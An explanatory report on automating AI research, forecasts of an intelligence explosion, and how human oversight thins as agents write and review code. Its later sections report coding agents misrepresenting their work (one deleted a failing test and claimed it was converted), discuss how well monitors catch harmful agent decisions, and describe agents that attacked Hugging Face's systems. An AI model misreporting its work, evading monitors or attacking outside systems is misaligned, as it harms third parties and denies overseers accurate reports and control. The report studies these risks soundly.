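Researchers may not need experiments near frontier size. They already predict how large models will perform by training a series of much smaller ones and extending the trend, and AI could make those predictions better. But this approach could miss ideas that look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design that the transformer replaced. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at about 10^15 operations of training compute and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated an advantage of about 91 times at the scale where the transformer first appeared in 2017.

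A lab that tested the transformer only at the smallest size would have badly underestimated it. Testing at both sizes would have shown the transformer's advantage growing, and the lab could then have guessed the advantage at larger sizes for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier run. So the example supports small experiments, provided that researchers run them at several sizes and the trend continues. Ideas that fail or succeed abruptly at large scale would still need large tests.

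The same finding creates another problem for an explosion driven by software alone. If many of the best ideas pay off mainly in larger models, then software progress has depended partly on growing computing power and would slow if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithms help only with enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers could invent far better algorithms but gain almost nothing until the company bought more chips.

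Better software also lets each experiment use fewer chips, but better frontier models may offset this saving. If training becomes twice as efficient, an experiment of a given quality needs half the chips. But the company can also train a better frontier model with the chips it has, and if experiments have to keep up with that model, they end up needing as many chips as before.

A company can also waste less of its computing power. Some of these savings are limited, since code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Avoiding bad experiments could save more. When experiments take most of the research compute, an AI that could rule out half of them beforehand as pointless would free a large share of a company's chips. But this takes research judgment, the skill in which AI has improved most slowly.

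### Kaplan's account of recent progress

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence on the role of computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). Kaplan wrote that software progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run.

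*My picture of the present in AI* also attributes most of overall AI progress to software, perhaps 60 or 80 percent, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data.

The disclosure suggests that outside estimates of software progress may be too low. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate how much computing power the company uses for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Researchers attribute to software whatever progress computing power can't explain, so if they overestimate the computing power, they underestimate the software progress. If outsiders thought a new model took four times as much compute as it really did, but were right about older models, they would understate the software gain by a factor of four. A higher rate of software progress would mean a higher r, unless research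 effort had also grown faster than outsiders thought.

Still, the 10^26 figure doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with a fixed supply of chips. It covers single training runs, while the objection from Whitfill and Wu's alternative model is about experiments. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. As Tadepalli argues, Anthropic's research compute probably grew quickly in 2026, so the software gains may have depended on that growth. If training runs stay the same size while the supply of chips grows, a company can use the extra chips to run more experiments instead of larger ones. This would ease the bottleneck on experiments, but only while the supply keeps growing.

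The figure also leaves out some models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that "most" would still be accurate if Anthropic's largest models took more than 10^26 operations to train. If the biggest advances came from those models, training compute mattered more than it appears from the figure.

According to 机器之心, three successive Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had nearly the same pre-training loss, about 0.279. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5. Most of that gain must have come from reinforcement learning and other later training, which most estimates of r leave out. But reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from better methods.

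### Training time, data and checking

Even with plenty of chips, a company may have to wait three months or more for a frontier training run, about as long as the tenth doubling in the accelerating example above. On Chan and colleagues' faster path, software efficiency would be doubling about every twelve days by the time progress was ten times as fast. A company couldn't train a new frontier model from scratch for each doubling, but it could keep improving the same model through post-training. It could also use efficiency gains to shorten runs, since a training method that is twice as efficient reaches the same ability in half the time. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

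Training data could run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem where a computer can check the answer, as in math, coding and parts of AI research. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive lab experiment.

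How easily a change can be tested also affects which parts of AI research speed up. It is easy to test whether a change makes a model run faster, but hard to find out whether a new network design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to test until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only one of two equally costly steps in training, the total cost can never fall by more than half. An observer could mistake the early part of such a spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

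A loop that works only on easily checked tasks might still sustain itself for a long time, because AI would have to get better at finding improvements to AI but not at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring rapid advances in math and software while messier work changed much more slowly.

### Feedback through hardware and money

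A company can also increase its supply of chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to develop even better models. AI also helps design chips, and could eventually help build and run the factories that make them. This loop is slower than the software one, since factories and data centers take years to build.

Leading companies can temporarily increase their chip supply faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. Even if they could have acquired all the rest, their supply would have grown only a little more than fourfold. The world's supply grows that much in about fourteen months, so they would have been only slightly more than a year ahead of where a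 constant share would have put them. Local opposition can also delay the data centers that house the chips. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even a weak hardware loop matters, because the effects of the loops add up. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself when the combined strength of the software and economic loops is more than 1. A gain of 9 percent per point, against a threshold of 15 percent, gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. The loops that run through money, chips and data would then need to supply only the other 0.4, though the resulting acceleration could take years to appear.

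Nobody has good estimates of how strong those other loops are. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown faster, but most of the money they spend comes from investors. Spending on hardware can therefore grow faster than revenue as long as investors expect large profits. If they stopped expecting them, the hardware loop would weaken even if the models kept improving.

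## Is AI's growing role an early warning of a faster takeoff?

AI's growing share of the work at AI companies is only a weak warning of a fast takeoff, because that share would probably have grown whether or not a fast takeoff was coming. A measured rise in the pace of research is a stronger warning, but still far from proof. In November 2026, one researcher put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10 to 20 percent, while another who had followed the same evidence put it at more than 50 percent.

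### What counts as a warning

An observation is an early warning of a fast takeoff only if it is more likely when a fast takeoff is coming than when one isn't. Sunrise is not a storm warning, for example, because the sun rises on calm days as well as stormy ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 have a fast takeoff and 80 don't. Suppose also that AI comes to write most of the code in 90 percent of the futures with a fast takeoff and 80 percent of the others, since coding agents are useful in both. AI then writes most of the code in 18 futures with a fast takeoff and 64 without one. Someone who sees AI writing most of the code should therefore raise their estimate only slightly, from 20 percent to 18 out of 82, or about 22 percent.

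Now suppose someone finds that the pace of research has doubled. If such a doubling occurs in 60 percent of the fast futures and 20 percent of the others, it occurs in 12 of the 20 fast futures and 16 of the 80 others. The chance of a fast future then rises from 20 percent to 12 out of 28, or 43 percent.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

new chance = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the chance before the observation, a is the probability of the observation if a fast takeoff is coming, and b is its probability if one isn't. The starting point matters a good deal:

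| Chance at the start | After a high AI share of code | After a measured doubling of pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% | 43% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% |

With the same invented numbers, a low AI share of code would have been more informative than a high one. A low share would occur in only 2 of the 20 fast futures and 16 of the 80 others, so seeing one would cut the chance of a fast takeoff from 20 percent to 11. A fast takeoff more or less requires AI that can write code, so a high share removes one reason to doubt that a fast takeoff is coming but is only weak evidence that it is.

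A measured speedup can also be wrong, or real but caused mostly by something other than AI's growing role. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but extra chips or a late gain from reasoning training may explain part of that. Someone who takes these explanations seriously might expect such a finding in 30 percent of the slower futures instead of 20, which would make the updated chance of a faster takeoff 33 percent instead of 43.

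Signs of a faster takeoff shouldn't count as separate evidence when they have the same cause. When a company adopts better agents, its AI-written code, the hours its agents run and its spending on them all go up. Someone who has already accounted for one of these increases learns little from the other two.

### Why it could be an early sign

When AI takes over a task, the work no longer has to wait for a person to do it. By Amdahl's law, automating the last tasks raises the maximum speedup far more than automating the early ones. Cutting the human share of the work from 50 percent to 40 percent raises the maximum from 2 times to 2.5 times, while cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent raises it from 50 times to 100 times.

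Toner and colleagues describe a future in which AI first makes research about 20 percent more productive, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. The faster progress soon overcomes AI's remaining weaknesses. They also describe a "fizzle", which could look much like the first scenario in its early years. AI takes over just as much of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so the models' abilities level off early.

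Research could speed up a great deal before automation is complete. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, people could spend most of their time on the small share of work that sets direction, so each person would steer far more research than before. It expects the resulting acceleration to compound. But if people always had to do 5 percent of the work, progress could never be more than 20 times faster, however good the agents became. At that speed, a company with enough chips would still make a year's progress in less than three weeks.

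Preparation may also take longer than the time between the warning and the takeoff. Anthropic points out that countries needed decades to build the trust and the inspection systems behind arms-control treaties. If a similar system for AI took three years to build, and the first unmistakable sign of a fast takeoff came one year ahead, governments that waited for that sign would be two years late. So it can be reasonable to start preparing before the evidence is strong enough to justify confidence that a fast takeoff is coming. Participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but most agreed that preparation should begin now.

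### Clark's forecast and Anthropic's three scenarios

In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 30 percent chance that a frontier model will be able to train its successor on its own by the end of 2027, and a more than 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. Clark called this a reluctant view and based it mainly on public test results, which suggest that AI can already do most or all of the engineering in AI development. Clark expected a demonstration with a smaller model first, perhaps within a year or two.

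Clark gave 2027 the lower figure because research takes some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. One of the best examples at the time came from a team that used a Google model on about 700 open math problems, got 13 solutions, and considered one of them mildly interesting. By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. That weakens Clark's reason for caution, at least if creativity in mathematics predicts creativity in AI research.

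Clark will count it against the forecast if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028. In that case, Clark will conclude that current technology has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

Clark's 60 percent is the chance of automation, not of a takeoff. If automation had an even chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, for example, the forecast would imply only a 30 percent chance of one.

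Anthropic set out three possible futures in an article a month later. Clark was one of the article's two authors, so it is not independent support for the forecast.

- The trend stalls. Growth that looked exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, or chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it would still expect major changes as today's models spread through the economy.
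- AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading here.
- AI systems build their own successors. Progress then goes as fast as the available computing power and new efficiency gains allow, and people mostly check the results. Daily life might still change slowly, because nobody can learn in a month what a drug does over decades of use.

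A company where AI writes more than 80 percent of the merged code could be in any of these three futures. Even in a stall, the share would stay high, because the agents would keep working. We need to know whether models are still improving to rule out a stall, and who decides what to research to tell the other two apart. We can learn almost nothing about who makes those decisions from AI's share of the code.

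### Are coding agents just better tools?

Programmers have built software with software since the 1950s. A compiler, for example, turns the code people write into the instructions a chip carries out. Compilers have produced nearly all of those instructions for decades, so by a crude count, most programming was automated long ago, and no explosion followed. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI research tools in the same way, comparing them to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

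The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless the trend breaks in the future, for example through recursive self-improvement.

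After Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, Narayanan warned against reading it as a sign of an explosion. People can hand tasks to AI without automating them, and automate tasks without automating a whole process. Even an automated process might not bring faster progress, self-improvement or an explosion. Narayanan's best evidence comes from ordinary software companies, where many teams already have AI write nearly all their code. These teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. A year earlier, many people had expected that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote that much of the code.

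The reply is that when Anthropic writes code faster, its coding agents may improve, which isn't true of, say, a payroll company. METR also measured faster progress at Anthropic while the company rated none of its work as fully autonomous, so progress can speed up before the earlier steps in Narayanan's chain are complete. But the experience of ordinary companies is good evidence that a high share of AI-written code has little effect by itself.

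### Are the hardest tasks still to come?

Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, and would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every defined task. Toner and colleagues describe a similar future, in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress might be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

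The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade, but he changed his mind in the fall of 2026, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a year later AI solved the Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions, but it solved the problem without that ability. He thinks a machine that tirelessly works through well-defined problems would be even more useful to an AI company than to mathematicians, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas the company mainly wants to know whether a training method works.

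The argument's weak point is its comparison between formal proofs and AI research. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but the value of a new training method may not be clear until someone has run a large, expensive experiment. Someone also has to decide what to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) takes up a criticism from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game.

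Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as pre-training loss. Others could be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. On data, he cites a study he helped fund, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and more synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

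This is a good answer for pre-training but a weaker one for post-training. An AI that worked only on reducing the loss would have missed the large gains that Claude Sonnet models made through post-training. The video-game test is closer to a measure of general ability, but a company could train its models on thousands of games without making them much better at anything else.

### Will the trend flatten?

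Dan Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, distinguishes a one-time jump from compound growth. Davies points out that if AI replaced every lawyer by 2030, it could not replace them all again in 2031. Similarly, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI can't rise by another 80 points.

But automating AI research differs from automating the work of Davies' lawyers, because AI research can improve the AI that does it. Whether that produces compound growth depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured well.

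In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. The gap shows how much the answer depends on uncertain estimates of how far AI speeds up research and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Naam expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

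Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. One doubling is acceleration, but runaway acceleration would require further doublings, each arriving sooner than the last.

Narayanan sees another reason why progress could slow. By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas. Narayanan thinks it is probably too early to know whether this will hurt AI companies.

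### Do the companies gain from alarm?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) connects talk of self-improvement to money. He notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. The report also appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to building self-improving AI.

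This is a good reason to ignore a company's dramatic statements, but not to believe the opposite. If a company would make the same claims whether or not a fast takeoff was coming, the claims shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely one is. Measurements can be evidence, because a company can't produce any result it likes if unpaid outsiders such as METR check the work. The redactions are the more serious problem, since readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

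### How each side explains away the evidence

Toner and colleagues' workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and other organizations in July 2025. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important things.

Skeptics and people who expected fast progress could each explain evidence that seemed to favor the other side. Models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which a skeptic could see as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Those who expected fast progress saw the growing share of automated tasks as support for their view, because they thought each automated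 task would help automate the next. Skeptics thought AI was using up the easy tasks and would soon stall.

The two sides therefore disagree about both the starting chance of a fast takeoff and how likely each observation is in each future. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a believer starts at 50 percent and uses the earlier probabilities for a measured doubling, 0.6 in a fast takeoff and 0.2 in a slow one. The believer moves to 75 percent. A skeptic starts at 5 percent and expects AI to have growth spurts even in a slow takeoff, so uses 0.5 and 0.4. The skeptic moves only to 6 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions, but the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 69.

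The workshop's organizers concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance. If nobody has hit a bottleneck yet, there might not be one, or it might lie just ahead. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast takeoff.

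One partial remedy is for people to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that skeptics did this twenty years ago. They said they would worry when AI agents escaped from containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major math problems, perhaps even a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened, and Aaronson criticizes people who respond by choosing a new test. His criticism is fair when it is aimed at people who once accepted the old tests. But AI would eventually pass those tests in a slow takeoff too, so they are better evidence that AI has become powerful than that it will improve much faster from here.

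### What 25 AI researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, usually because of limits on computing power or data. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

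These numbers overlap, so at least 11 people both saw a severe risk and expressed doubts about an explosion. Many thought that automated research would make every other risk from AI arrive sooner, which could happen even without an explosion.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one skeptical argument after another turn out to be false. Skeptics replied that the companies need to impress investors. Some academics also admitted to pressure in the other direction, because colleagues might treat anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot.

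The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, aiming for a range of views, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The answers are also more than a year old and predate the rapid spread of agents in 2026.

The researchers also suggested milestones, some of which are now hard to check. One researcher, at a frontier company, proposed a time horizon of 40 hours. The best models may already have reached it, but METR cannot measure horizons that long with any confidence. Another suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. Estimates for Anthropic in 2026 range from about 2.5 to 12 times, so it is unclear whether the company has reached it. A PhD student wanted to see an AI invent a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a fairly large model. That would test research judgment better,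 but it would not show that progress was accelerating.

### The odds in November 2026

On November 27, 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about how likely AI is to set off an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves it more competent than any human expert.

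| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor: 30% by the end of 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | Explosion before 2029: 10–20%; full automation: median of 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | November 27, 2026 | Explosion before 2029: over 50%; full automation of AI research: slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

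Erdil doubts that, with a fixed supply of chips, better software alone could keep the loop going long enough to fit roughly ten years of progress into six months. He is not pessimistic about AI in general, and expects it to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects full automation to speed up research so much that AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, will soon disappear.

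Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and Bayes' theorem supports this. An observation would have to be four times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one to move Erdil from 20 percent to 50, or nine times as likely to move him from 10 percent to 50. The measured doubling in the first example was three times as likely, so one or two stronger signs could bring him to 50 percent.

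They also agreed that the world needs a plan in either case. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should center on an explosion. He had already argued in his introduction to Naam's article that AI will probably soon be far better than humans at most things, with or without an explosion.

### What would tell the two futures apart?

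The most useful observations are those that a slow takeoff would make unlikely. Several of these come from the indicators that Toner and colleagues proposed:

| What to watch | If a fast takeoff is coming | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | It doubles again, sooner than before and without a matching increase in chips | It levels off once AI has taken over most of the coding |
| Work left to people | It keeps shrinking | Researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do |
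| Choice of experiments | Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments that AI designed | People still choose the expensive experiments |
| Self-improving agents | Each version is better at finding the next improvement | Each round of changes yields less |

A second doubling of the pace of AI progress would be the strongest sign, because a one-time gain from faster coding could hardly explain it. Another sign would be a company letting AI choose which experiments to run, because computing power is scarce and the company must trust the AI's research judgment. Changes in hiring would be less useful, because AI could take over researchers' work before the company adjusted its staff.

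Toner and colleagues arrange AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, then to generating ideas, and finally to strategy and leadership. The clearest signs may come late, because there may be little evidence of AI's ability at the top of the ladder until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each step to the next. If it mastered experiments two years after engineering and ideas only six months after that, strategy might follow soon. If it got stuck at ideas for several years, a fast takeoff would look much less likely.

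Another indicator is how much data AI needs to learn a new kind of work. An AI that could automate AI research but needed a large new dataset for every other field would take time to affect the wider world, even if progress inside the company that built it had accelerated dramatically. If it could learn new work from a few examples, that delay might almost disappear.

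## Can people still follow what is being built?

People at the leading AI companies still know what their systems are for and whether they pass their tests, but some have stopped reading the code. AI produces more than people can review, and it now does much of the reviewing too. There is fairly good evidence that human reviewers give each line of code less attention than before, and some evidence that relying on AI weakens understanding. Nobody has measured whether the companies have already lost knowledge they need.

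### How a team loses track of its own work

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day and a colleague spent half an hour reading them, after which both understood the change. With agents, the engineer submits 800 lines a day, which take four hours to read with the same care. The colleague also submits 800 lines a day, which someone else has to read. The team can either let changes pile up, which makes human review the bottleneck, or read them less carefully. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is already the constraint at Anthropic.

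An AI reviewer relieves the pressure by reading every change, so the colleague looks only at what it flags. But the colleague then learns nothing about how the rest works, and code review used to spread that knowledge through a team. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites older studies of ordinary software projects. In one, reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. In another, the level of participation in reviews helped predict how many defects turned up after release.

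With even less time, people stop opening the code and read only the agent's summary. Most summaries are accurate enough. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, when it had deleted a test that it failed to convert. At that rate, someone who reads 50 summaries a week will see about one that is seriously misleading, and may have to open the code to identify it. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's organization, Transluce, so the rate at AI companies could be different.

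Finally, people lose skills they don't use. An engineer who has not traced a fault by hand for six months will be slower at it and more likely to ask an agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who hand work over to automation lose some of the ability they need to oversee it. Each step then makes the others harder to reverse. For example, a team that can no longer read its code quickly has more reason to let AI review it.

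Knowledge also used to spread through small favors. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's June 2026 article, said that asking a colleague for help with a script created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but colleagues no longer learn what each other is working on. The office hours that one OpenAI team stopped holding probably also helped people keep up with each other's work.

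### What people at the companies have said

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a 2026 statement on AI risk that people are becoming less able and less willing "to take true ownership" of research that the models drive. Selsam added that people increasingly depend on the models even to perceive what is going on, and wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known by the pseudonym roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced, though roon thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

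An Anthropic employee described feeling, on days when everything works, that nothing they do matters. On days when everything breaks, the employee said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This fits the sequence above, because a lack of understanding does little harm until something goes wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and in July 2026 published a scale of how organizations adopt AI. Cherny put Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Neither step includes a check that anyone understands what the agents produce. At step 3, most checking is done through automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive as input, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and a person steers by stating what they want.

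These accounts come from a few people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common the experience is. Someone who is worried about AI risk may also describe the change more starkly than their colleagues would. But the accounts are much alike, even though these people work on different things at two competing companies.

### Less attention for each line

Open-source projects publish their review records, unlike companies. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes in each quarter they studied. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. They separated out accounts that merged 300 or more changes in any one quarter, because those accounts use automation tools to submit changes in bulk.

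| Who submitted the change | Share of changes that another person reviewed | Human comments per thousand lines, relative to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contributors, no AI detected | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% |
| Ordinary contributors, AI detected | Typically 8 points lower | 36% |
| Bulk accounts | Fell below 30%, from about 50% | Only 3–7% of changes got any line-by-line comments |

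Reviewers still looked at most changes from ordinary contributors, but wrote less than half as many comments per line. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If comments per line fell to between 36 and 46 percent of their old level, the total comments on one contributor's work rose by between 0 and 30 percent. Reviewers therefore seem to be doing about as much as before, or slightly more. This calculation is rough because it applies a rate for all ordinary changes to the output of a typical contributor.

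Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, especially if an agent has already fixed the obvious mistakes. AI tends to write more lines of code for the same task, which lowers comments per line even if the reviewer is just as thorough. The lower review rate for AI-written changes disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a small number of very active people probably account for it.

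The comparison between AI-written and other code is also weak because the group without detected AI must include plenty of AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17 percent of changes by the end, but many people who use AI leave no trace of it. The undetected AI-written code could explain why comments fell in both groups. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, where a reviewer usually knows the author and can ask questions in person.

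Code quality can hold up even when developers give each line less attention. One way to check is to measure the share of changes that a company later reverts, or undoes. If a company doubled its output with AI and this share did not rise, that would suggest that its code had not become worse.

The number of problems could grow even if the share of reverted changes stayed steady. If the firm used to revert 2 changes out of 100 and now reverted 4 out of 200, it would have twice as many problems to find and undo. A team also reverts only the faults it notices, so this measure would miss code that works but that nobody understands. Such code could cause trouble a year later, when someone has to change it.

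### Does relying on AI weaken understanding?

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In their experiments, developers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without help from AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it. They also weren't significantly faster on average. Because the assignment was random, the difference in skill can't be due to weaker programmers choosing to use AI.

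The experiments tested people who were learning something new, so they are weaker evidence about experts who already know a system well. Such an expert may lose little by letting an agent write the next part. But people in AI research have to learn new things all the time, since the methods change every few months. New employees also have to become experts. If agents do all the simple debugging, in five years a company could have few people who can do the difficult kind.

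Companies have a commercial reason to prevent this loss of understanding. Anthropic found in its Claude Code usage data that agents do more good work for people who understand the problem, so a team that loses its understanding should get less out of its agents. But the loss is gradual and easy to overlook, while the time saved by not reading the code is obvious immediately.

### What replaces human reading

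Where people no longer read everything, companies rely on automated tests, AI reviewers and monitors, which are automated systems that check what agents do and flag or block some of it. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time. Anthropic published these figures on how it oversees them:

| Stage of oversight | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions analyzed in August | More than 1 billion |
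| Decisions the monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for a closer look | About 100,000 a week |
| Transcripts that reached a person | About 50 a week |

The monitor must have blocked more than 21,000 decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. People saw about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, which are records of what an agent did. They could hardly have read them all, because reading 100,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people a full working week. The system makes oversight possible at this scale by sending people only a tiny number of cases, so the quality of oversight depends almost entirely on how well the automated stages choose them.

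The financial journalist 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, points out that the share of blocked decisions is not an error rate or a measure of how often agents do something dangerous. A monitor could block 20,000 decisions in a month because agents made 20,000 harmful ones and it caught them all, because they made 200,000 and it caught a tenth, or because they made none and every block was a false alarm. The figures therefore can't show how many harmful decisions agents made, and a low block rate is good news only if the monitor misses very little.

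To find out, a company could have people check a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed. Bodkin and colleagues discuss another proposal, in which a company directs an AI system to interfere with research and sees whether its everyday oversight catches the interference. Either test would give the share of harmful decisions that get through, which is missing from the table. It would also help to know what the 50 weekly transcripts contained and how many turned out to be real problems.

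Anthropic also reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. The most natural explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but the rate would also fall if people paid less attention. Corrections also don't show that a person understands the code, since someone can correct an agent several times just because the output looks wrong.

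Investigators face the same problem when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up.

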